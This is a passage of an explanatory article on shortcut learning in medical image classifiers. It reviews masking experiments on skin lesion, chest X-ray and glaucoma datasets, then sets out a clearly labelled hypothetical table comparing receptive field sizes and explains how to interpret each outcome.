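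The surroundings still helped, by about 11 points with the large box on ISIC and 7 on Atlas. Because the benefit carried over to Atlas, it can't all come from a quirk of ISIC. Bissoto and colleagues think the two collections share the same bias. They labelled seven possible causes, including rulers, hair and ink marks, but found only modest correlations with the diagnosis. Because they retrained the networks at every stage, the results show that the surroundings predict the label, but they don't show that an ordinary skin lesion classifier relies on them.

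### Chest X-rays without the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took all their COVID images from one small public collection and their other images from elsewhere, so a classifier could succeed by recognising which collection an image came from. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, resized X-rays so that the shorter side was 360 pixels and blacked out a central square up to 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet to identify each image's source from among four collections.

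With the largest square hiding the centre of each X-ray, AlexNet separated the COVID collection from the other three with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99. Maguolo and Nanni then trained it to separate COVID images from the rest, with the centre still hidden, and took the non-COVID test images from a collection not used in training. The AUC fell to 0.68 and 0.62 for two of the collections and to about 0.4 for the third, which contained only children's X-rays. The network labelled nearly every image as COVID.

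Published COVID classifiers could therefore have scored well without using the lungs, but this experiment can't show that they did, because it trained AlexNet on masked images. A narrow receptive field might not have prevented this, because one collection had visibly stronger contrast than the others, and a network can probably detect that in a small patch.

Sourget and colleagues used both versions of the test on a large Spanish X-ray collection. Networks retrained on images with the lungs hidden by a rectangular mask reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for each of the five conditions. Networks trained on whole images did better on all five when tested with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. The second result is stronger evidence that ordinary networks use the surroundings, although some of the surroundings are relevant, such as the heart, which remains visible when a mask follows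 the outline of the lungs. A radiology resident found only two of 35 conditions in images without the lungs.

The same paper shows how easily a mask can reveal the label. In a test on glaucoma, an eye disease, networks trained on only the optic disc had an AUC of 0.78. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for one class, the AUC rose to 1.0. A mask of fixed size and position avoids this, as long as it is large enough to cover the object in every image.

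### A hypothetical comparison of three field sizes

Suppose a lesion is about 30 pixels wide, and a developer trains networks with fields of 33 pixels, 129 pixels and the whole image. The table shows four invented outcomes, with same-site accuracy first and new-site accuracy second:

| Outcome | 33 pixels | 129 pixels | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores move apart | 88% / 85% | 91% / 80% | 94% / 71% |
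| Both scores rise | 75% / 70% | 86% / 81% | 92% / 87% |
| Equal drop | 90% / 74% | 91% / 75% | 91% / 74% |
| Narrow field drops most | 86% / 62% | 89% / 74% | 91% / 82% |

The developer should compare new-site accuracy, not the size of the drop, since a network that guesses has no drop. Small differences may be due to chance. With 500 test images, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

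If the scores at the training site and the new site move apart as the receptive field grows, the wider networks probably use something that does not carry over to the new site. Same-site validation would select the whole-image network and lose 14 points at the new site. As with the needle CAMELYON lesions, adding more patients from the training site would help distinguish a stable hospital cue from features that match the labels by chance.

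**If both scores rise**, the task seems to need context, so the whole-image network is the best choice. That network may still rely on a shortcut that both sites share, such as chest tubes. An object-removal test could help detect this.

If accuracy drops equally for all the networks at the new site, field size makes no difference to the drop, provided that the effective fields really differ. The cause could be a local cue, such as scanner noise, or harder cases at the new site. Training a network on images from the new site would help separate these explanations. If it also scores about 75% there, the cases are probably harder. If it scores 90%, the original networks probably failed to adapt to the new conditions.

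If accuracy drops most with the narrow field, the narrow network probably relies on a local shortcut because it can't see enough of the core feature. The developer should keep the wide field and try to weaken the shortcut by changing the training images.
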